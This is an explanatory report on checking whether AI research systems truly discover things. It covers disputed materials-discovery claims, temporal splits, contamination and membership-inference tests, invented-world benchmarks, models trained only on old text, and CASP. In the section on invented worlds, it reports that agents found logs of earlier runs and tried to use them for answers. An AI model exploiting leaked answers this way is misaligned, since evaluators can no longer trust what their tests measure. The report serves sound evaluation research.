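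Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him conceding that a human could analyse the samples better and explaining that the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication but still needed a knowledgeable human to work out what the robots had made.

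*Nature* later published a correction, which Chemical & Engineering News reported in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials". The researchers also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The two sides still disagree about what many of the samples were, since Leeman and colleagues thought the software had misidentified most of them.

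### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

MatterGen, which Microsoft announced in January 2025, generates crystal structures to match specified properties. Its developers, Claudio Zeni and colleagues, discussed the problem of disorder in their paper. They also compared MatterGen's output with a large reference collection that included the main database of experimental structures. To show that the predicted materials could be made, their collaborators synthesised one, TaCr2O6, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The Decoder reported it as a new material.

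Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the sample was a disordered compound first reported in 1971. The compound was in MatterGen's reference collection, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data. The published structure looked different from the old one because it showed the crystal from another angle. Rotating it by 90 degrees puts the atoms in the same places, within measurement error.

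The predicted compound has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, whereas the known one has equal numbers. Nobody had reported the exact 2:1 ratio, so it was new in a very narrow sense. But tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this structure, so anyone could name an unreported ratio. A new ratio might still matter if it gave the material better properties. The goal of the MatterGen search was a material that is very hard to compress, but the known compound resists compression better, at 181 gigapascals against 169 for the new sample.

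The sample probably did not have the predicted ratio either. Juelsholt reanalysed the original X-ray data and got 57% chromium and 43% tantalum, which is closer to the known compound than to the prediction. The original analysis distorted the estimated proportions by assuming that the atoms in the crystal do not vibrate, which is impossible. Juelsholt warns that the new figures could be wrong too, because the original paper did not describe the instrument, and recommends measuring the sample again.

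Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so the article contains no reply from them. The article also does not show that MatterGen only repeats its training data. Juelsholt looked through the other compounds Microsoft released and could not identify any others that were already known, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had described as probably disordered. But TaCr2O6 was the only predicted compound that Zeni and colleagues had made in the laboratory, so the claim of a new material depended on it.

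### Why some claims held up better

| System | What its developers announced | What the evidence supports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | It worked out an unpublished mechanism in bacteria | It completed a mechanism that its sources partly described |
| Robin | A novel treatment for dry macular degeneration | A new reason to test a known eye drug, supported by tests on cells |
| Kosmos | Seven discoveries | Three reproduced findings, and four contributions that need outside confirmation |
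| A-Lab | 41 novel materials | Up to 36 intended compounds, not necessarily new to science |
| MatterGen | A new material | A close relative of a compound known since 1971 |

The two materials claims were narrowed most, both for the same reason. Each team had relied on a database to check what was new, and the check missed a known compound that was described differently. The automated novelty checkers for research ideas similarly miss old methods under new names. Making the compound could not reveal the error, because a known compound forms just as readily as a new one. Chemists who knew the older literature found the errors, in MatterGen's case after more than a year.

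In biology, people close to the work did much of the searching for earlier results themselves. Peltz counted the earlier vorinostat papers, Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first ROCK inhibitor to its source, and Penadés acknowledged that the pieces of the answer were already published. Readers could then see which step the system had added, and a claim to one step is harder to overturn than a claim to the whole discovery. Co-Scientist and Kosmos were also checked against unreleased findings, so nobody could say that they had copied the complete answer.

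But in every case the developers or their collaborators chose the problem, and they usually chose which results to present, so these cases do not show how often such systems succeed. In the CACHE drug-discovery contests, by contrast, the organisers set the problems and score every entry.

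## Is it enough to test on results newer than the training data?

Testing on newer results is not enough, although it helps. A model cannot have memorised a result that first appeared after its training cutoff, so a temporal split rules out memorisation, the simplest explanation for a correct answer. But the recorded dates are often wrong, and a recent result may closely resemble older ones. A system may also reach a new result by taking an obvious next step that many research groups are about to take.

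### How to build a temporal split

Researchers in literature-based discovery were using temporal splits before large language models existed. In 2009 Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt proposed time-slicing, a broader test than repeating Don Swanson's fish-oil finding. The evaluator chooses a date and gives the program only medical articles published before it. Starting from one term, such as the name of a disease, the program ranks other terms that may have an undiscovered connection with it. A term counts as correct if it first appeared together with the starting term after the chosen date. The evaluator can then count how many of the proposed terms were correct and how many of the correct terms the program proposed.

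A language model has already learned from its training text, so the evaluator also has to choose a date after the model's training cutoff. The evaluator then picks results that first became public after that date, removes later documents from everything the system can read, and records the system's answers before comparing them with the results. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* applies this procedure to research questions in astronomy. It also requires every question to cite the earlier papers behind it, and a program rejects the submission if any of those papers is too recent.

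The same protocol recommends waiting at least four years for later papers to accumulate. For a model whose training data end in January 2026, that means waiting until at least 2030. Evaluators who cannot wait can either restrict only the documents they give the model, accepting that it was trained on later text, or use a model trained only on old text.

### A paper with two dates

Google posted the Co-Scientist preprint in February 2025, 11 months before Claude Fable 5's training cutoff of January 2026. But *Nature* didn't publish the paper until 19 May 2026, so an evaluator who went by the journal's date would treat its findings as too recent for the model to know. If the model correctly answered a question about how cf-PICIs acquire tails from unrelated phages, it could be recalling the preprint.

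The date that matters is when a result first became public, which may have been in a preprint, a conference talk or a thesis. Databases often record a different date. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) checked whether hypotheses from an AI system later appeared in papers, and initially counted 40 that did. In 13 of these cases, the recorded date was when a journal or conference volume came out, so the work may have been public earlier. Another paper was in the index twice, and the second copy had the date it was re-indexed, so an old paper looked new.

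### What else breaks a split

Developers do not always publish a training cutoff. Choi could not find one for GLM-4.7, the model that wrote the hypotheses, and used its release date of 22 December 2025 instead. This is cautious because training ends before release, but it left only about nine months of later papers to check. Even a published cutoff can be too early if it covers only the main training text and the developer later fine-tunes the model on newer material.

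A cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can forecast which papers will be cited most. It generally sets the cutoff at January 2025, but uses 1 September 2025 for GPT-5.2, whose training data run to the end of August. However, the forecasting questions it describes concern papers from two conferences that took place before that later cutoff. GPT-5.2's training data could therefore include those papers, though not their citation counts from November.

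Live search can compromise a test more than a model's memory of its training data can. In *MATTER-OF-FACT*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) paired claims from materials science papers with false ones written by a language model, and asked models which were feasible. Guessing would score 50%. The models could search the literature, with or without a filter that removed anything later than the source paper.

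| Model | Search with the date filter | Search without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 71% | 87% |

Without the filter, a model could find the source paper itself or later papers that cited it. The training cutoff made almost no difference in a version of the test without search, where o4-mini scored 69% on claims from before its cutoff and 71% on later ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may have memorized more.

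Date filters can also let through papers published after the cutoff. ShadowMiner's search for similar earlier work treated any paper with only a year on record as published on 1 January, so the check on eight of the 103 hypotheses may have used such papers.

The evaluator can also leak the answer by choosing or wording questions with hindsight. In the astronomy protocol's first trial, people who knew the later literature edited the ten questions before submission. One question originally assumed that the planet HD 209458 b has unusually little water in its atmosphere. The editors changed it to ask whether the low figure was real or an artefact of the analysis. Three later studies found that it was an artefact, and this became the trial's main success. According to the paper, the edit did not give away the answer, but the later refutation could count only because of the new wording.

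Data about old papers can also reflect later events. Ye and colleagues gave models citation counts for papers from 2021 to 2024, but collected those counts in October 2025. The counts therefore partly reflected which topics and authors had attracted attention after the cutoff.

### New structures in familiar poses

Even when all the dates are correct, a test item newer than the training data can require little beyond what a model has already learned. The best evidence comes from cofolding models, which take a protein's sequence and the chemical formula of a small molecule, or ligand, and predict the structure of the two bound together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all trained on public structures released up to 30 September 2021. The test set, Runs N' Poses, contains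 2,600 high-quality structures released after that date.

The researchers then measured how similar each test structure was to the closest one in the training data. They multiplied the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins had in common by how much the two bound ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. If the pockets were 90% alike and the ligands 80% alike, the similarity would be 72 out of 100. A test structure would score low if either its pocket or its ligand's pose was unfamiliar, even if the ligand itself was familiar.

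A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions and its contacts with the protein were mostly right. All four models had higher success rates on structures more similar to the training data. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand poses.

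Several checks support this reading. The trend held when the researchers judged success by the ligand's position alone, and when they kept only one structure from each cluster of similar ones. The second check matters because the largest cluster held 171 structures of a single coronavirus protein. Many of the successes in the low-similarity groups involved ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the cofactors that many enzymes share. When the researchers excluded those ligands, success tracked similarity even more closely.

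The training data usually contained a protein similar to the one being tested. Even among structures with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with its nearest match in the training data. Each model predicted the shape of the binding pocket correctly in at least 90% of cases, but the models could not reliably place a ligand in a new way in a pocket that was already in the training data.

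A single average would hide this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 80% of familiar structures and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 70% of the test structures are familiar, it scores 62%. A company whose structures are 90% unfamiliar would get only 26%. The usual check for physically impossible structures wouldn't reveal the difference either. About 67% of the successful predictions in the less similar half passed it, compared with 72% in the more similar half, a gap within the margin of error.

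Waiting for newer structures does not solve the problem. Boltz-2, a later model, had a training cutoff of 1 June 2023 and more than 25,000 additional structures to learn from. More of the test structures therefore resembled something in its training data, but it did not seem to do better on those that didn't. As the public archive grows, fewer of the structures released after any given cutoff will be unfamiliar. Common filters for near-copies, like those that AlphaFold 3's developers used, also miss many cases because they compare protein sequences and chemical formulas, and two quite different molecules can bind in the same pocket in nearly the same pose. As with the overlap between PDBbind and its test set, the right measure of similarity depends on what the model could copy.

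*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* likewise found that cofolding models have trouble with new binding poses. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The team had hundreds of unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. On 489 of these, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data.

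The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the pocket was not new to them. Kim and colleagues also compared ligands by chemical structure rather than pose, and Škrinjar and colleagues had shown that chemical comparisons miss many similar poses. The models did poorly when Mac1 changed shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swings open, and only four of the 19 in which its backbone twists. A drug company could rely on these models more for a well-studied protein than for an unfamiliar pocket.

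### Forty hypotheses that later papers matched

A research idea can't be checked against a single correct answer, so some evaluators check whether it appears in later papers. Choi's ShadowMiner extracts simple statements from papers about AI that link methods, tasks, datasets and problems. It then looks for gaps, such as a dataset that several similar methods have used but another similar method has not. GLM-4.7 uses these gaps as hints to propose hypotheses.

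Choi gave ShadowMiner literature on nine topics, all from before 1 January 2026, and it produced 103 hypotheses. For each one, a search picked out later papers, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether any of the top five took the same core approach to the same problem. It found a match for 40 hypotheses (39%). The table shows how each of three checks would change that count.

| Hypotheses counted | Matches out of 103 |
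|---|---|
| All that o3 matched | 40 |
| Without the old paper that had a false date | 39 |
| Only those matched to a paper with a reliable first-release date | 27 |
| Only those that a second model, GPT-5, also judged a match | 18 |

GPT-5 checked only the 40 matches, so it could lower the count but not raise it. The search could also have missed matching papers for the other 63.

A match does not show that the hypothesis was correct, because the judge checked whether a paper tried the same approach, not whether the approach worked. A match also does not show that the idea was original. If nine methods have been tested on a dataset and a tenth has not, several groups may already be testing the tenth. There is suggestive evidence of this in ShadowMiner's own novelty check. Later papers matched 57% of the hypotheses it had labelled as already existing, but only 34% of those it had labelled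 new. With only 92 hypotheses compared, the difference could be due to chance. The match rate also varied from 17% to 67% between topics, perhaps because some were much more actively researched than others.

Interpreting the 39% requires knowing how often an ordinary hypothesis would have matched. If routine extensions of recent papers would match 35% of the time, a match from ShadowMiner is almost no evidence of unusual foresight, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If they would match only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 8. Choi's control compared each hypothesis with papers on an unrelated topic and found one match in 103, which shows that o3 does not accept everything, but not how often routine hypotheses would match. A proper baseline would have the same judge assess routine hypotheses on the same topics, written from the same literature, without knowing which hypotheses were routine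 and which were ShadowMiner's.

Even with that baseline, match rates favour ideas that other people were about to have. If ShadowMiner proposed an idea that nobody else would think of for ten years, that idea would count as a failure after nine months.

### How well do random questions do?

The astronomy backtest includes the kind of baseline that ShadowMiner lacks. Its larger version covers the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with 4,040 papers from before 2021 and 5,754 from 2021 to 2026. For each question, a search retrieves the eight closest later papers, and GPT-4.1 judges whether they answered the question, made progress on it, raised it independently or ignored it. It separately judges whether they refuted the question's premise. In the table, "taken up" means any outcome except being ignored.

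| Source of the questions (125 from each) | Taken up | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier papers, asking whether the main result holds | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| The most cited earlier papers, asking the same | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for the most valuable open questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts between earlier papers, in a fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| The same conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

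Later papers took up almost three-quarters of the random questions, so being taken up is weak evidence of insight. In the first trial, which used a smaller collection of papers, later papers had taken up all ten of the edited questions. In the larger collection, they had taken up eight of those ten.

GPT-4.1 had the highest share of questions taken up because its questions were broad. Only 5% named a particular planet or other object. Later papers answered 15% of them, which is not reliably better than the 11% for random questions. Questions based on conflicts between earlier abstracts did better. A simple program found pairs of abstracts that disagreed about whether a substance was present in the same object, and GPT-4.1 only had to phrase the disagreement as a question. The version with fixed wording used no language model, so memory cannot explain its 25%. The result is evidence that the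 program can find promising questions, but astronomers could also see these disagreements and had good reason to resolve them, so they might have asked the same questions without it.

Memory does not seem to have helped GPT-4.1 much either. A further test checked the model's questions against papers published after cutoffs of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. For the 2024 cutoff, all of those papers were newer than the model's training data. Later papers answered about 15% of the questions for the first three cutoffs and 16% for the last. With 50 questions per cutoff, the test could have missed a modest effect.

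All these percentages depend on the judge. When GPT-4.1 was given papers retrieved for a different question, it still labelled them as taking up the question 20% of the time. Two human annotators who labelled 90 questions reached a kappa of only 0.17, not far above chance. Two of the newest models agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.60, so checking one model against another would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. The comparisons between methods are more reliable. When two other models rejudged some of the main comparisons, they sometimes found a tie but never reversed the order.

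On 17 August 2026 the project also fixed a set of 200 new questions from four of its question generators. In 2031 or later, it will collect papers from 2027 to 2030 and judge the questions against them. No model that exists today can have read those papers, but the test will still need a baseline and a reliable judge.

### Forecasting citations and grading evidence

*Proof of Time* tests models on outcomes that anyone can look up, so no one has to judge whether an answer counts as a match. In one task, a model sees four papers from the same conference and year and picks the one that will have the most citations. Matching the conference and year keeps an older paper from winning merely because it has had longer to collect citations. Some of the models work as agents that can search a folder of earlier papers but not the internet. Ye and colleagues call the benchmark "semi-verifiable" because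 the outcomes are facts but only stand in for the quality of an idea. Citations also depend on how visible a paper is.

In another task, models predict which of four award levels a paper received. Ye and colleagues compared papers from 2021 to 2024 with papers from 2025. If the models had memorized the awards, they should have done better on the older papers, but seven of the 11 did better on the newer ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47.2% to 29.5%. Random guessing would give 25%, so GPT-5.2's 3.5% probably has a cause other than poor judgement of papers. Across the benchmark's tasks, 29% of the agent runs the researchers examined ran out of turns before finishing. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of papers may also differ in difficulty.

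*TruthInsightBench* relies less on dates. Its 40 tasks come from studies published between 2018 and 2024. The four agents it tested all ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that had probably seen some of those studies in training. Its "protocol-level blindness" covers the agent's workspace but not the model's weights.

The scoring offers some protection if an agent remembers the original findings. At most ten of the 100 points for a task depend on matching those findings, and most of the rest depend on the evidence the agent produced. The four agents scored between 58 and 60 overall. They earned about 80% of the points for traceable evidence but only 11% to 16% of the points for testing rival explanations and running controls.

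They also earned 83% to 87% of the points for novelty. These scores don't support the paper's inference that the blinding worked, because the judge compares each claim only with literature from before the original study came out. An agent that recalled the study's published conclusion would therefore get credit for novelty.

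## Can an evaluator tell whether a model already knew the answer?

An evaluator can sometimes show that a model already knew an answer, but can rarely show that it did not. Dates show only what a model could have seen in training, so evaluators also question the model, measure how well it predicts a text, change the problem, take away its sources, or use a model trained only on old text.

### Asking the model about the paper

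The easiest check is to name a paper and ask the model to describe its contents. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used this check on a system that writes research proposals in machine learning. The system receives a problem taken from a 2026 paper and may search only earlier literature, but four of the five language models tested came out between March and May 2026, so they could have seen some of the papers in training. The researchers gave each model only the titles of ten randomly chosen papers and asked it to describe their contents. None of the 50 answers showed any knowledge of the paper.

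Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this check "cannot detect latent, paraphrased, or method-level memory". A model that had learned a method from a blog post could propose it without recognising the paper's title. Choi describes the same gap in ShadowMiner, whose model may have absorbed a paper's idea without absorbing the paper itself. The sample was also small, because all five models were asked about the same ten papers. If a model could recognise a quarter of all the papers, there would still be about a 6% chance that it recognised none of ten chosen at random. Including some papers that the models had certainly seen would help, since a model may not recall even those from a title.

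Liu and colleagues trained a version of IdeaScientist on 14,500 other papers from the same months as the test papers. Research groups often work on similar ideas at the same time, so this version could also have learned a method from a training paper and proposed it for a test paper. But the training raised the system's overall score only from 73.5 to 74.6, so any such effect was small.

The model that judges the answers can have the same problem. One of the three models on ShadowMiner's critic panel came out in April 2026, and Choi warns that it may have used knowledge of later papers in its judgements.

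Some evaluators instead compare a model's scores from before and after its training cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) did this for GPT-4.1. At least one of the model's top five forecasts was right in 74.4% of cases from periods its training data might cover, and in 72.8% of cases from later periods. The 95% interval for the difference is −5.3 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper does not conclude that its benchmark is free of contamination, because the two sets of cases also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

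### Statistical tests for training text

A language model tends to predict text from its training data better than other text. Membership inference uses this tendency to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so a simple test called Zlib compares the model's error on a text with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks it.

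To find out how well such tests work, researchers need a model whose training data are public. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected texts from inside and outside the training data, matching the two groups in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. They discarded an outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the texts could not tell the two groups apart.

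The researchers scored each of 18 tests by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance. The best tests, including Zlib, averaged 0.68. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Zlib averaged only 0.59 on pre-training text, the broad collection of web pages, code and papers that a model learns from first.

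A score of 0.68 is too low to rule out that a model has seen a paper. If the test's values for training texts and outside texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of outside texts will catch only about 16% of training texts. An evaluator who thought it 50% likely that the model had seen a paper would lower that estimate only to 47% after a negative result.

Other studies found even weaker results. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no test did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an experiment on models whose developers had deliberately put one set of benchmark questions into the training data once and another set twice. All the methods scored within a few points of chance. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership tests work much better on text used for fine-tuning,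 the smaller round of training that follows pre-training.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. A single text leaves little trace among so many others. It is also not always clear what counts as being in the training data, because an outside text may overlap heavily with it, and a paraphrase of a training text no longer matches the original.

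To test whether a model has seen a recent scientific paper, an evaluator might compare that paper with others that are certainly too new for the model to have seen. But the newer papers may also use newer terms, and the test may pick up that difference instead of whether the model has seen the paper. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two groups of texts, some tests' scores changed by as much as 0.42.

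*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns against treating undetected contamination as acceptable. Even a perfect membership test would show only that a paper was in the training data, not that the model used it to answer. Recitation is better evidence of this, as when Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a SWE-bench fix from memory.

### Rewriting known equations

Evaluators can also change a known problem so that the remembered answer no longer fits. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this for equation discovery, the task BACON performed on planetary data. A system receives a table of numbers and a description of the variables, and has to find the equation that produced the numbers. Earlier tests used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but language models often recite those equations after seeing the variable names.

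The researchers made 111 new problems by rearranging those equations. As a simple illustration, textbooks give the gravitational force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r². Solving for distance instead makes the target r = √(Gm₁m₂/F), the same law in a form that few books print. Another 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. An equation for a chemical reaction rate might contain the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

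The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the 128 problems with invented terms, the best overall average was about 14%, and the highest score in any field was 28.1%, in materials science. The systems ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, so these scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

The gap between Feynman's original equations and rearranged versions of them is more informative. Among equations of equal complexity, systems did much worse on the rearranged ones. On the originals, the Llama model's error also fell abruptly in the first few attempts, as it would if the model were reproducing a memorized formula. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of memorization, because Shojaee and colleagues removed any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without the data and did not filter the originals this way. Even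 after that filtering, GPT-4o-mini recovered 7.2% of the rearranged equations from the descriptions alone.

Rewriting an equation doesn't remove everything a model might have memorised. *A-SR* (2026), which describes a newer equation-finding system, notes that rearranged equations can keep recognisable algebraic patterns and that the descriptions still give useful hints. A model that has memorised the gravitational law could rearrange it with school algebra. A lower score on rewritten equations isn't clear evidence of memorisation either, because an unfamiliar form may be harder to find even for a system that doesn't rely on memory.

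### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

A model cannot have read about the rules of an invented world. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five such worlds, built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and networks of cause and effect, but each follows about five rules that do not hold on Earth. The rules are secret, to keep them out of future training data.

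Their system, Albert, is a set of agents that can run on different language models. An Explorer makes initial observations with three to six simulated instruments. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses, a Director chooses one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. These three steps repeat until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Other language models count how many of the true rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

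| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

These results are good evidence that the models can find some rules by experiment, since they had no text to recall the rules from. They also did better than models from six months earlier. But the scoring is generous. Each figure is the best of three runs, so a model that fully solves a world in a third of its runs would get full marks about 70% of the time. Wrong rules also aren't penalized, so a model that found three correct rules could add two false ones and get the same score.

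Even here, answers leaked in early runs, when some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to use them, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from one another. In an earlier version of the report, *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), they also worry that worlds built with a model's help may be "rigged in the models' favour". The same objection applies to *LLM-SRBench*, because GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's invented terms and judged whether they were new, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was then tested on it.

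The worlds are also much simpler than a laboratory, and they have no scientific literature. A model could do badly in them because it applies Earth's laws, even though knowing those laws would help it with a real problem. Doing well in them shows that a model can discover rules, but not that it did so when it correctly answered a question about real biology.

### Taking the sources away

If a system does much worse without a source, it was relying on that source. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins from CASP16, the 2024 round of the structure prediction contest. The agents could write programs but could not use specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold 3. They worked either with databases of known protein sequences and structures or without them.

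The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS score of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. GDT_TS runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted protein chain lies close to its true position.

The drop of nearly 33 points measures how much the agent depended on the databases under these conditions. It does not show that the agent was copying answers or that it cannot predict structures, because the databases contain evidence as well as near-answers. For instance, parts of a protein that tend to mutate together often touch, and these parts can be identified by comparing the sequences of related proteins. Specialised programs, including AlphaFold 3, use this evidence too. Similarly, if an evaluator withheld the gene measurements in the veltrosin example, a system that could have worked out the drug from them would fail.

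An evaluator can learn more by comparing different kinds of protein. The agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when the databases held a close structural match, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no match. This suggests they were good at adapting a known structure and much worse at predicting an unfamiliar one.

The score without databases does not measure reasoning alone either, because the CASP16 proteins date from 2024 and the models may have learned about some of them in training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people had "totally underestimated" coding agents at this task. This can be true even if the agents depend heavily on databases, since a biologist who wants a structure would normally let the agent use them.

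### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to rule out memory is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such models "vintage", a term they credit to Owain Evans. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to a note by Willison (2026), also titled *Introducing talkie*. Economic historians at the University of Zurich and their colleagues made Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and were trained on 80 billion tokens.

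Later text easily gets into such collections. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, which can contain modern text. The model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals and other series that the catalogue dated by their first volume, which let volumes from decades later pass the filter. They also report that talkie correctly named who was US president in 1936.

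To measure the leakage, they asked several models about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows the share of events for which a model gave correct information beyond what was in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
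| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events partly reflect weak recall. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events from the period its training text was meant to cover. If it recalls leaked events equally badly, its training text may cover about 3% of the later events rather than 0.6%. Questions about famous events also don't measure how much later physics got into the training text, and a single stray article could give away the answer to a physics test.

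Fine-tuning can also bring in modern ideas. Developers often use answers or feedback from a current model to train a model that only continues text to answer questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues instead took TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for later knowledge.

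Luo, Shinnick and colleagues mention that such models could be used for the "Einstein test", a test of whether a model could arrive at relativity from what physicists knew before Einstein. They did not run it. A model's cutoff would determine which theory it could be tested on. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, so a 1913 model could be tested only on general relativity, GPT-1900 on both theories, and talkie on neither.

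A failure would show little, because these models are weak. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, talkie got 55.8% right and TypewriterLM 43.3%. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, got 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77.4%. The supply of old text is limited, which restricts how much training data developers can add. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training data and the evaluator's questions did not reveal the idea. For example, an evaluator would supply one of Einstein's two postulates by asking what would follow if the speed of light were the same for every observer.

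### What a system's logs show

Logs are the best evidence that a system retrieved an answer through tools, as in Cursor's study of Claude Opus 4.8, because they record the pages it opened and the commands it ran. Logs can also be used to check citations. During training, IdeaScientist's agents lost most of their reward for an output if it cited a paper that they had not read in the current stage or received from an earlier stage. This penalty guards against citations to unread papers, but a system can still open a paper, cite it, and take its main idea from memory.

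An evaluator can detect recall from training in a model's logs only if the model mentions what it remembers, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter. The absence of such a remark does not rule out recall, so evaluators could not tell from Aletheia's logs whether it had seen the published solutions in training.

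## What have the blind protein-structure predictions of CASP shown?

An evaluator who tests a model on problems whose answers have not been released does not have to work out what the model remembers. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested programs this way since 1994. Every two years, research groups receive the amino acid sequences of proteins and predict each protein's three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure prediction program, became well known through CASP. Similar methods have predicted RNA structures poorly there.

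### How a round works

Laboratories determine protein structures mostly with X-rays or electron microscopes and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. CASP's organisers ask these laboratories for proteins whose structures they have solved, or expect to solve soon, but have not made public. In the timetable for the 2026 round (CASP, 2026), the organisers released the first sequences in late April and the modelling season ended on 31 August. CASP's call for targets requires each laboratory to keep its result out of papers, preprints, conference material and the archive until modelling ends.

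Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. They cannot compete in the part they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. In CASP16, the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets from 56 laboratories, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

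Usually a laboratory has already solved the structure, so a correct prediction is a rediscovery in the strict sense. Some laboratories submit a sequence before solving the structure, and in those cases a correct prediction is a discovery.

The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, from "global distance test". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the largest percentage of amino acids that it can bring within 1 ångström (0.1 nanometres) of their true positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four percentages:

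GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

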